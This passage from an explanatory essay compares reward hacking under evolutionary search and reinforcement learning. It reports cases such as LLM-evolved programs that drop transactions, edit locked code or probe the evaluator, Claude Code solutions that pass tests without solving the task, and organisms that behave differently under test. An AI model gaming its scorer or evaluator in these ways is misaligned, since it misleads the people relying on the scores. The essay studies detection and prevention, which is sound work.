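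The paper's conclusion that the advantage of evolution "largely vanishes" is too strong as a general claim. The comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving at that point. When Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three systems tasks with another model, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 30% on average. The evidence about the exploit itself is much stronger, because anyone can count the transactions in a schedule.

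With the Google model, the audit found no false schedules among 118 winning programs, though it found three false prices in Cloudcast. Some models may be less likely to produce a particular exploit, but the difference could also be luck. If the true rate were still 2.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no false schedules in 118 runs.

### Would it matter if the model knew what the designer wanted?

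A language model that has been given the task description probably has the information that a schedule should contain all the transactions, since almost any description would imply it. A random mutation is made without that information. The false schedule is a fitness exploit whatever produced it, though both the mathematicians and Georgiev and colleagues speak of the model cheating. The information still matters because it affects how often exploits appear and what the designer can do about them.

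The published cases don't show whether a model recognised the designer's intention and ignored it. The missing cut in the eviction policy looks just like an ordinary programming mistake. Language models make such mistakes, and selection would have favoured this one even if it was accidental.

The edit to the locked code seems more suspicious, but the evidence is unclear. Poudel and colleagues say that OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentioned the markers, so nobody had told the model to leave any code alone. But elsewhere in the paper they describe a prompt that asks for changes to the marked region, and the model also received the full parent program, presumably including the marker comments. They suggest that models that reason before answering would be more likely to respect such markers. That is plausible, and the model in this run had its reasoning turned off, but they did not test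 it.

It is harder to redefine the length of a list by accident, but the account is one sentence from an interview, with no record of the prompt or of any reasoning by the model. A language model could also have reached the trick in small steps, with selection rewarding each one.

In the IBM data, the model apparently never produced the three-transaction trick when it saw only the task description, but it did in a few runs where it saw earlier programs. If any of the 8,000 independent samples had contained the trick, independent sampling would have scored about as well as AdaEvolve, and the ratio would have been close to 1 instead of 5.06. The model may have worked out from the earlier programs what the scorer rewarded, or it may have made a series of harmless-looking edits, and selection kept the ones that raised the score. The exploit was rare even with this feedback, so chance may also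 explain some of the difference.

Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers would need to count exploits among all the model's proposals before selection, because the survivors depend on the scorer as much as on the model. They could then show the scorer's code to the model in half of the runs and hide it in the rest. Careless slips should be about equally common in both halves. If the model proposed incomplete schedules much more often when given the code, which shows that nothing counts the transactions, it would be using its knowledge of the loophole.

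They could also give the finished exploit to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the code does the task. If the answer was reliably no, this would show that the model could recognize that the code failed the task, but not that it had done so while writing it. As a third test, they could add one sentence to the prompt, such as "every schedule must contain all 300 transactions", and measure how far the rate of exploits falls.

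That last experiment would also test a remedy that ordinary genetic algorithms don't offer. The hiker can tell the language model that she needs water. If it follows that instruction, it will propose far fewer bags without water, but selection will still go by calories. Suppose the model leaves out the water only once in 1,000 proposals. In a search with 8,000 proposals, it will produce about eight bags without water, and the chance that it produces none is about 0.03%. If one of those bags holds all the food, it will score higher than every bag with water.

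## How does this compare with reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

Language models can also learn from scores directly, without a population of candidates, usually through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) adjusts its policy, usually a neural network, to earn more reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models.

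The same definition of an exploit applies in reinforcement learning, since Skalse and colleagues originally wrote it for policies. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates it for language models, where a policy's score is the average reward of its responses to a set of prompts.

The two methods still differ in ways that could affect how they fail. Evolutionary search usually scores a whole trial at once, keeps many candidates, changes them at random and may alter bodies, circuits or code. Reinforcement learning usually rewards individual actions and trains one policy in calculated steps, and it changes only the behaviour. A reinforcement learner might also seem to have information about its reward that an evolved circuit can't have.

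### Points that an agent can collect again and again

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and their colleagues trained an agent on it with the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

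This behavior doesn't require step-by-step rewards. An evolution strategy that was given only total scores did much the same in Q*bert, an Atari game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter describe two of its networks in *Back to Basics* (2018). One lured an enemy over the edge and died with it, but the points for the enemy earned a new life, so the network could do this repeatedly. The other finished the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random until the cubes began to flash. The game never moved on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Learning programs at that time typically scored in the tens of thousands.

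In both games, the agent could collect points repeatedly without making progress. Suppose a boat can earn 1 point per second by circling, or 50 points by finishing the race after 10 seconds, which ends the game. An evolutionary search that adds up the points over 100 seconds will favour circling, which earns 100 points, over finishing, which earns 50. If each trial lasts only 30 seconds, circling earns just 30 points and the search will favour finishing.

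Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so that a point t seconds away counts as γ^t points, where γ is slightly less than 1. Circling forever is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and finishing is worth 50γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, circling wins by 100 to 45. With γ = 0.95, finishing wins by 30 to 20. Both methods can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on how the designer counts later points.

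Dharna and colleagues collect other cases of the same kind. In the strategy game StarCraft II, Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem.

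A designer could avoid these loops by rewarding only the final goal, but an agent may never reach the goal by chance. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, winning is so rare that developers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Layzell faced the same trade-off. Random circuits almost never oscillated, so he rewarded strong output.

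Training for language models has also made the contrast less sharp. A common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, often scores each complete response once, and calculates

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

It then makes the words in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. A single score for a whole response is similar to a fitness score.

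An evolution strategy can still give several responses a single reward because it changes the model before testing it, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out. That paper compares a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about what it knows. A score based on this comparison could penalise a model that claims to know everything, which no check on a single response would catch. But if the score counted only consistency, a model that claimed to know nothing and got every question wrong would get a perfect score.

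### One policy can contain many behaviours

In evolutionary search, an exploit spreads through the population because the algorithm copies the individuals that use it. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability that a policy gives high-scoring responses, which can closely resemble an exploit taking over a population.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment in which GRPO trained a language model against an unreliable automatic test. Before training, 56% of the answers that the test accepted were already wrong. After 20 rounds and only 320 responses, that figure had risen to 98%. The test accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

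A population offers some protection if the algorithm maintains variety. In a MAP-Elites grid, for example, an exploit in one cell need not displace a legitimate solution in another. The trained model gave a correct answer only about once in 45 attempts, though a team that noticed the problem could restore an earlier copy.

On the other hand, an evolutionary run usually returns its highest scorer, so one exploit among thousands of legitimate candidates can make it fail. The three-transaction schedule, for example, was rare but became the best result of its search. In reinforcement learning, the final policy reflects an average over many responses, so an exploit that it produces once in 1,000 responses does little harm until training makes it more common.

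### Random changes and gradients

A genetic algorithm can cross a region of bad scores in one lucky mutation, as one apparently did when it put carbon atoms at the same point. Reinforcement learning often adjusts the policy in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, so it might seem less likely to find an isolated exploit.

But this gradient describes how the policy's probabilities affect its expected reward, so the reward in the game or simulator doesn't need to rise smoothly toward the exploit. If the policy has a small chance of taking an action that triggers a bug, the agent may take it once, receive a large reward and become more likely to repeat it. The agent can't learn the exploit this way if it never tries that action.

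Evolution strategies also make it harder to separate evolutionary search from reinforcement learning. Suppose a setting is at 5.0 and the strategy tests 4.9 and 5.1. If 5.1 scores 3 and 4.9 scores 1, the strategy raises the setting. Over enough random tests in many directions, the average move approximates a gradient, although the strategy never calculates one.

Nor does an exact gradient prevent exploits. Nguyen and colleagues produced unrecognisable images that fooled a classifier with both gradient ascent and evolution.

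### Changing the body as well as the behaviour

Several of the strangest evolved exploits required a search that could change the design of the body or circuit being evolved. A reinforcement learning policy that controls a robot with a fixed body can't turn the robot into a tower, and one that plays games can't make a radio by connecting an open switch to a copper track.

However, that difference is between typical projects, and the designer can change it. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning in a two-dimensional physics simulator later produced body-shape exploits closely related to Sims's falling creatures. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write code can also produce many of the programs that LLM-driven evolution can.

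Keeping the body fixed removes some loopholes but leaves others. After Samvelyan's team closed the shield loophole in StarCraft II, the agents found a way to break the simulator, even though they could only give orders to existing units.

### Does the learner need to observe its reward?

Thompson's circuit did not receive its fitness as an input. The genetic algorithm used its fitness score to choose parents. In most reinforcement learning, the reward likewise goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the policy, and the policy does not have to receive it as an input. "The agent maximises its reward" is shorthand for what the policy and training algorithm do together.

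An agent can also exploit a judge without a description of how the judge works. In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare short video clips. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. People preferred those clips, and training made the movement more common. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

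Evolution can favour candidates that change the evaluator. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answers did this by accident. In an account that Dharna and colleagues quote, a program from FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. A program needs access to the memory to do this, but it doesn't need access to its score.

Observing the reward matters more within a single lifetime. An agent that sees its score rise after an accidental action can repeat that action immediately, while an evolved candidate without this feedback must already have the trick encoded in its genome. Language models may combine the two situations, since their prompts can include scoring rules or earlier high-scoring programs.

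### Why evolution strategies might avoid narrow exploits

Evolution strategies do have a property that could protect them from some exploits. Let θ be the list of numbers at the centre of the search, ε random noise from a standard bell curve and σ the size of the noise. The simplest version tries to maximise

average of F(θ + σε)

instead of F(θ) itself. A solution therefore does well only if small random changes leave most of its score intact.

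Suppose θ is a single number. An exploit scores 10, but only within 0.01 of one point, and everything around it scores zero. Elsewhere, an intended solution scores 1 over a wide range. The table gives the average score when the search is centred on the exploit.

| Noise | Samples that hit the exploit | Average score at the exploit | Average score at the honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 0.40 | 1 |
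| 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 68.3% | 6.8 | 1 |

At noise of 0.1, the honest solution wins even though the exploit's peak is ten times as high. The two are equal at about 0.08, and the exploit wins at 0.05. The honest solution's advantage at higher noise is the same one that broad peaks have in "survival of the flattest", and it disappears if the designer returns the best single sample instead of the centre.

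The protection depends on the exploit's width and score. At noise of 0.1, an exploit that worked over a width of 1 would keep nearly its whole score of 10. A narrow exploit can also be selected if it scores enough. If an honest game of Q*bert scored 20,000 and the flashing-cubes bug gave a million, a strategy that averages raw scores would favor the bug whenever it worked in more than 2% of the perturbed networks, even if the rest scored nothing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a strategy that ranked its networks instead, which limits the effect of a huge score, but it still found the bug.

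Noise protects better against an exploit that is narrow in several directions. If it requires two settings to be equally precise, its average score at noise of 0.05 is 10 × 0.159², or about 0.25, and the honest solution now wins. A language model has billions of settings, but many of them may hardly affect a given exploit, so their number alone doesn't show how fragile the exploit is.

Noise can also rule out good solutions that need finely tuned settings. The search selects for robust solutions, and an exploit can be more robust than the solution the designer wanted.

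### An experiment with short answers

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models. They were the first to apply an evolution strategy to every parameter of models with billions of parameters, and their method needs only 30 randomly altered copies of the model in each round.

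To compare the two methods, they trained a model called Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward for a response was

−| length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer |.

The model was trained on two questions, "3 + 5" and whether penguins can fly if all birds can. It was then tested on eight others, such as what the capital of France is, with 20 responses to each. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds.

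The reward formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so for "3 + 5", any single symbol gets the same reward as "8". Models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols.

Users of GRPO often discourage such changes by adding a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how much the model's responses differ from the original model's. Qiu and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty, β, and used no penalty with the evolution strategy. The table gives results from the first version of their paper, published in 2025, with rewards on a scale where the best is about 1.

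| Method | Setting | Mean reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy | noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy | noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward. The evolution strategy matched GRPO's rewards while staying closer to the original model, and its results varied much less between runs.

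Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference, though they call their account a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence. First, GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives it many chances to sample a single symbol that earns a high reward. Their altered models always output the most likely next word, so a meaningless symbol appears only if an alteration makes it the most likely one. Second, the smoothing argument applies, because a single exploit usually has no good solutions around it.

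The experiment is too small to support a general claim. The two evolution settings in the table cover eight runs of one model. If the strategy hacked the reward in one run out of five on average, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs. Qiu and colleagues don't say how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, so readers can't compare the rates. GRPO also stopped hacking once the penalty was strong enough, although finding the right strength required a search.

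The task is also unusually favourable because the exploit doesn't outscore the intended solution. A meaningless symbol and a correct "8" earn the same reward, so the experiment only shows which of two equally rewarded solutions each method reached, starting from a model that could already answer such questions. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling scored higher than finishing the race. A stronger test would use a task whose exploit outscores every legitimate solution, and shrink the noise to see whether exploits appear when the smoothing argument implies they should.

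### Later comparisons on other tasks

Other researchers have since checked some of the paper's claims, but they mainly measured accuracy and lost skills. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the evolution strategy with GRPO on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, using two small models. GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. Qiu and colleagues had tested seven models on one of these tasks, an arithmetic puzzle, and found that the evolution strategy did better on all of them. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO versions, settings or test procedures may explain the disagreement.

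The evolution strategy also made the model worse at things it could already do. Its score on a test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best value, and kept falling after the new skill had stopped improving. The score stayed stable under GRPO.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports better accuracy from the evolution strategy than from GRPO on four single tasks, which supports Qiu and colleagues. But when one model was trained on the tasks in sequence, the evolution strategy changed the model's answers on unrelated tasks more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by a KL divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. The size of the effect varied a lot between runs, but the result weakens the idea that evolution strategies generally stay close to the original model.

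Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Many directions of change have almost no effect on the score, so nothing pulls the model back when random noise moves it in those directions. The squared distance it drifts is proportional to

(step size)² × number of parameters × number of rounds / population size.

In their experiments, the strategy's total change to the model was about 90 to 110 times as large as GRPO's.

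This drift isn't reward hacking, because it doesn't raise the score. But it can damage a property that the designer values but didn't measure, and the damage won't show up in the score. An evolution strategy could therefore avoid the meaningless symbols in one task and still lose an unscored skill in another.

Cognizant's lab replied in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), which reports that the lost skills often return later in training and that GRPO can also cause severe losses. With 30 altered copies per round, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by about 5 percentage points on average, but the drop nearly disappeared with 256 copies. Pulling the model's parameters gently back towards their original values after each round worked about as well and added only 1–2% to the running time. The lab says it will study the effects on alignment and safety next.

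### Loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) tested reinforcement learning and evolution on the same loopholes. The study used 72 simulated sets of rules, in which a language model proposed strategies and received a score for the outcome. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations whose loopholes had since been closed, 20 were synthetic rules with deliberately planted loopholes, and 20 were the same synthetic rules rewritten for fictional worlds. The main measure was the share of known loopholes each method found.

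All the methods were allowed the same number of attempts. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, used a language model to combine and mutate a population. Two simpler methods sampled strategies from an unchanged model, either all at once or in rounds that accounted for loopholes already closed.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
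| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Sampling all at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Sampling in rounds | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical rules. It and EvoPrompt were almost equal on the synthetic rules, but EvoPrompt did better on the fictional ones. Simple sampling did best on the fictional rules, which suggests that the original model could already produce many of those strategies without search.

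Liu and colleagues conclude that the search keeps moving into new loopholes because the model's parameters change. Their other evidence is that, on the historical rules, 91% of the strategies from reinforcement learning matched a known loophole, compared with 79% of EvoPrompt's. A language model judge also rated EvoPrompt's strategies as less specific and usually less feasible.

Their results don't support a general ranking of the methods, though. Reinforcement learning changed the model, while EvoPrompt changed only text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of what it could change. The choice of training rules also mattered. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, the best one trained on historical rules beat those trained directly on the synthetic or fictional rules by more than 15 percentage points, a larger gap than any between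 reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt.

Liu and colleagues also warn that their simulator simplifies real institutions and that the list of known loopholes is incomplete. A language model labeled whether each strategy matched a known loophole. Its labels agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, so small differences in the table may be due to labeling errors.

### Does the objective matter more than the algorithm?

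Dharna and colleagues argue that reward hacking "is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm", because similar behaviours recur under different methods. Their evidence includes the creatures that fell over to gain speed. They also mention a humanoid robot that learned to move on its hips with its feet barely touching the ground, although this, like walking on elbows, is not necessarily an exploit.

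These cases show that both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking, but anecdotes can't show that they do so equally often. The program-repair results are somewhat better evidence that the objective matters more than the search method, because GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than Kali's fixed list of simple edits against the same tests.

An algorithm can still make a particular exploit more or less likely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to optimise a language model: training its parameters, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. He shows that where a scoring error occurs affects which behaviour each method favours, and that the methods can't be ranked by risk using only how far each moves from the original model.

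Two hypothetical exploits show how the order can change. Suppose each scores 1 point more than any other response, and a designer uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. Once training has found the best balance between reward and penalty, each response has a new probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

If the original model produces the first exploit once in 1,000 responses, the exploit ends up in about 13% of responses when β is 0.2 and 96% when β is 0.1. If the designer doesn't train the model but picks the best of ten responses, she has a 1% chance of picking the exploit. An evolution strategy, however, might readily converge on the exploit if a wide range of small changes to the parameters made it the model's most likely response.

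The second exploit appears in one response out of ten, but slight changes to the parameters make it disappear. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten responses now selects the exploit 65% of the time, and reinforcement learning with β at 0.2 raises its share of responses to 94%. An evolution strategy with enough noise would avoid it, because the strategy averages the score over nearby parameters, most of which don't produce the exploit. The KL penalty mainly suppresses exploits that are rare in the original model, while smoothing suppresses those that small parameter changes remove. A designer who knew which kind to expect could choose the method accordingly, but could probably also use that knowledge to correct the score.

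## How can exploits be caught or prevented, and does fixing one end the problem?

When a designer finds an exploit, she usually changes the fitness function and runs the search again. The next run may return what she wanted or a different exploit, as happened after the first repair in two cases that Lehman and colleagues describe.

### Jumping creatures and organisms that played dead

Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally the search produced a tall tower that stood still but scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

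Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a "head" of a few large blocks on a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. A 70 cm pole can lift its foot about 70 cm this way, ten times as high as the creatures that actually jumped.

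Both of Krcah's scores depended on the height of a single point, which a tall body can raise without jumping. A stricter score would measure the height of the body's lowest part at each moment and take the maximum. The standing tower would score zero, and the toppling pole would score only for the small hop at the start.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to remove this effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

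Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. The system deleted fast mutants that responded differently, so the survivors didn't need to be aware of the test.

He then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability q has a 1 − q chance of passing a single test. With q at 0.9, one such mutant in ten passes and then benefits from the task 90% of the time. More tests would stop most of these mutants, but many that rarely perform the task would still pass. An organism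 with q at 0.1 has a 35% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

Ofria's final repair worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The earlier repairs had changed the test but kept it separate from the main population, where fast replication gave an advantage, so an organism could replicate slowly in the test and quickly in the population. Under the final rule, an organism could avoid removal only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, which was what Ofria wanted.

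### When patching converges

Lehman (2019) writes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that researchers often solve reward hacking by repeated patching, and that each patch may lead to a different exploit. Researchers rarely publish the failed versions, so nobody knows how many patches a typical project needs.

A simple model shows what the number depends on. Suppose a fitness function starts with m loopholes that the search would prefer to the intended solution, and each patch closes one but opens r new ones on average. If r is below 1, the expected number of patches is

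m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r).

If each patch opens r new loopholes on average, closing four loopholes and any that follow takes about 5 patches when r is 0.25 and 16 when r is 0.75. If r is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite. Krcah's second score opened a loophole that the first didn't have, while randomising the order of food and poison closed one without opening another, as far as anyone noticed.

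Some loopholes exist from the start but are found only after a patch removes an easier one. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulator. The playing area was infinite at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for leaving. The hiders later pushed the seekers' ramps out of the playing area through a corner of the boundary, at just the right angle. The simulator also let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers stood on boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter.

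Patching stops exposing new exploits once the search settles on the intended solution rather than any loophole it can reach. A longer run, or a language model that can write code GenProg couldn't, may still reach other loopholes. If the search can't express the intended solution, as was probably true for many of GenProg's bugs, patching every loophole it can reach leaves it with no solution.

### Looking at the winners

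The easiest precaution is to look at the best candidates. Krcah's scores looked like a breakthrough, but watching the animation was enough to show what had happened. Inspection takes longer if the candidate is a program of several thousand lines, and it may require an expert, as it did for Schoenauer's underground rocks.

Designers can start looking for exploits by checking unusually high scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a search on Cloudcast, the data-delivery task from the IBM audit. The researchers read the evolved programs and found some that searched the chain of running functions for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". These programs tried to use the evaluator to test several plans and submit the best one. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while the exploits usually scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above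 0.015.

This filter is easy to apply, but it would also discard a genuine breakthrough and keep any exploit with a modest score. A limit that comes from the problem itself doesn't carry the first risk. In one popular benchmark, a program places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, and its score is the sum of the radii. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when the circles are equal, which gives

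sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

No valid arrangement can score 3, so a designer can reject that score without examining the program, but she still has to check scores below 2.88.

### Rules that reject a candidate

A hard constraint invalidates any candidate that breaks it, whatever its score, while a penalty only subtracts points. A candidate can therefore break a penalized rule and still win if it gains more points than it loses. For example, if a schedule loses 10 points for each missing transaction but gains 15 by dropping it, the search will favor schedules that drop transactions.

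These checks usually take little computing time, and they work well when the designer can state the requirement exactly. For example, Poudel and colleagues' eviction policies had to return a fixed number of tokens, which a program can count. But the evaluator has to enforce the requirement. One of their good policies left the supposedly locked code intact only by accident, because nothing prevented the search from editing it.

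Constraints can also block good solutions that the designer never considered. Simulations of walking robots often end the trial if the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Dharna and colleagues report that the humanoid robot that moved on its hips appeared only after Batra and colleagues, who wanted to find varied ways of moving, removed this rule. A designer whose robot has to carry a tray would do better to keep the rule.

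### Held-out tests and independent code

A held-out test can catch candidates that depend on details of the cases used to select them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved less on test data than their progress during the search suggested.

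*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, provides some error rates. It gave agents 154 difficult programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and compared the results on those tests with human review, language-model judges and a check for edited test files.

On the 145 problems with clear specifications, seven of Claude Code's solutions passed all the visible tests without solving the problem in general. The held-out tests caught four of them, but also flagged two honest attempts that had failed a single test. The three solutions they missed used shortcuts that happened to work on both sets of tests. Such a shortcut might solve small cases properly and always answer zero for large ones.

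Both sets of tests came from the same pool, so they shared its gaps. The agents weren't evolving, so these figures don't show how often selection would find such gaps. But they do confirm that withholding some tests is a weaker check than writing tests of a different kind.

A held-out test also loses value each time the designer uses it to decide what to do next, because it becomes part of the selection process. Suppose a worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the designer keeps revising the fitness function and trying again until something passes, the chance that a worthless candidate passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

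A second, independently written simulator helps catch exploits, because an exploit of one program's bug will often fail in another. In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) used two simulators to evolve movements for Nao, a humanoid robot. This takes extra computing time and requires building the simulated robot twice. It also fails if both simulators have the same flaw. For example, Sims's twitching swimmers could have gained free energy in any two simulators that both used Euler's method with long time steps.

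The check also has to recalculate the score from the original data, since simply rerunning a program would reproduce errors like Cloudcast's false prices.

### Noise and varied conditions

A more accurate simulator would leave fewer errors to exploit, but it may take so long to build or run that it saves no time over using real robots. Roboticists in the 1990s therefore tried adding noise to their simulations. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measurements of the real one, and tested whether careful validation and the right noise would help controllers transfer to the real robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, a review of this and other early work, says the results confirmed the intuition that a simulation should match real conditions closely.

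*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) sets out sufficient conditions for a controller to transfer from simulation to reality. The idea is to hide features the simulator models badly in an "envelope of noise" by varying them unpredictably from trial to trial. A controller that relies on those features will score inconsistently, so selection will favour controllers that don't need them.

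For example, the vibrating soft robots needed long time steps. Suppose such a robot scores 10 when the time step is long and 0 when it is short, while a robot that actually walks always scores 3. If the designer uses a long step in half of the trials, the vibrating robot averages 5 and wins. If she uses one in a fifth of the trials, it averages 2 and loses. She could also take each robot's worst score instead of its average, and then a single trial with a short step would be enough to make the vibrating robot lose.

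Varying the conditions requires more trials per candidate, and the designer has to know what to vary. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) write in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot but gave no general method for choosing where to add noise or how much. They find it especially hard to see how to make these choices for walking robots.

Noise also can't remove an exploit that works under all the conditions. Sims's towers would have fallen over on a slippery or rough floor. Randomness even helped some of Ofria's organisms, which got past the test by performing a task at random.

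### Testing a few candidates on the real robot

Mouret and colleagues instead measured where the simulator was wrong and kept the search away from those places. Their robot had four legs and eight motors, and two numbers determined its gait. Its fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

Researchers first evolved robot gaits in simulation only. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. To find out why, they tried 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator, and mapped both sets of results. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so the simulator was accurate enough to be useful for some good gaits, though not for the ones that scored best in it.

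Nobody would normally run 5,500 tests on a robot, so their method learns from about ten. It compares the robot's path in each real test with its simulated path and records how far apart they are. It then predicts this mismatch for untested gaits by averaging the measured ones and giving more weight to those from similar gaits. If each weight is 1 divided by the squared distance d between two gaits, the formula is

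predicted mismatch = Σ(mismatch / d²) / Σ(1 / d²).

Suppose a new gait is at distance 1 from a gait with no mismatch and at distance 3 from one with a mismatch of 900 mm. Its predicted mismatch is (0 + 900/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 90 mm.

"Distance" here means the difference in how gaits behave in the simulator. Mouret and colleagues compared how far the robot travelled, the average height of its centre and its final heading. A gait that makes the simulated robot fly into the air is easy to recognise from its height.

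The search treated a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch as two separate goals. Every 20 generations, the researchers took the gait that differed most from the rest of the population, tested it on the robot, and updated the predictions. At the end, they chose the fastest gait whose predicted accuracy was above a set threshold.

The chosen gaits performed about as well on the robot as in the simulator, and they travelled farther on the robot than gaits from any other method tried. The other methods included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests, and adjusting the best gait from simulation in ten small steps on the robot. Surrogates that predicted the score itself outperformed simulation alone, but were not significantly better than evolving gaits directly on the robot.

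Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to predict where a simulator fails than to predict fitness. A surrogate for fitness has to learn from a handful of tests how a body moves, while a simple limit on height or frequency may be enough to recognise an unreliable gait. However, the method avoids fast gaits that the simulator models badly, and it didn't find the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm.

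This is good evidence for one robot whose controller has two settings. A robot with dozens of settings might need many more real-world tests. These tests also catch only errors in the simulator, not in the fitness function.

The same idea can help with changing conditions. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues note that researchers usually score controllers in only one or a few environments, which doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Mouret and colleagues suggest treating tests in many environments as the slow, accurate measurement and tests in a few as the fast one, and they describe the first results as promising.

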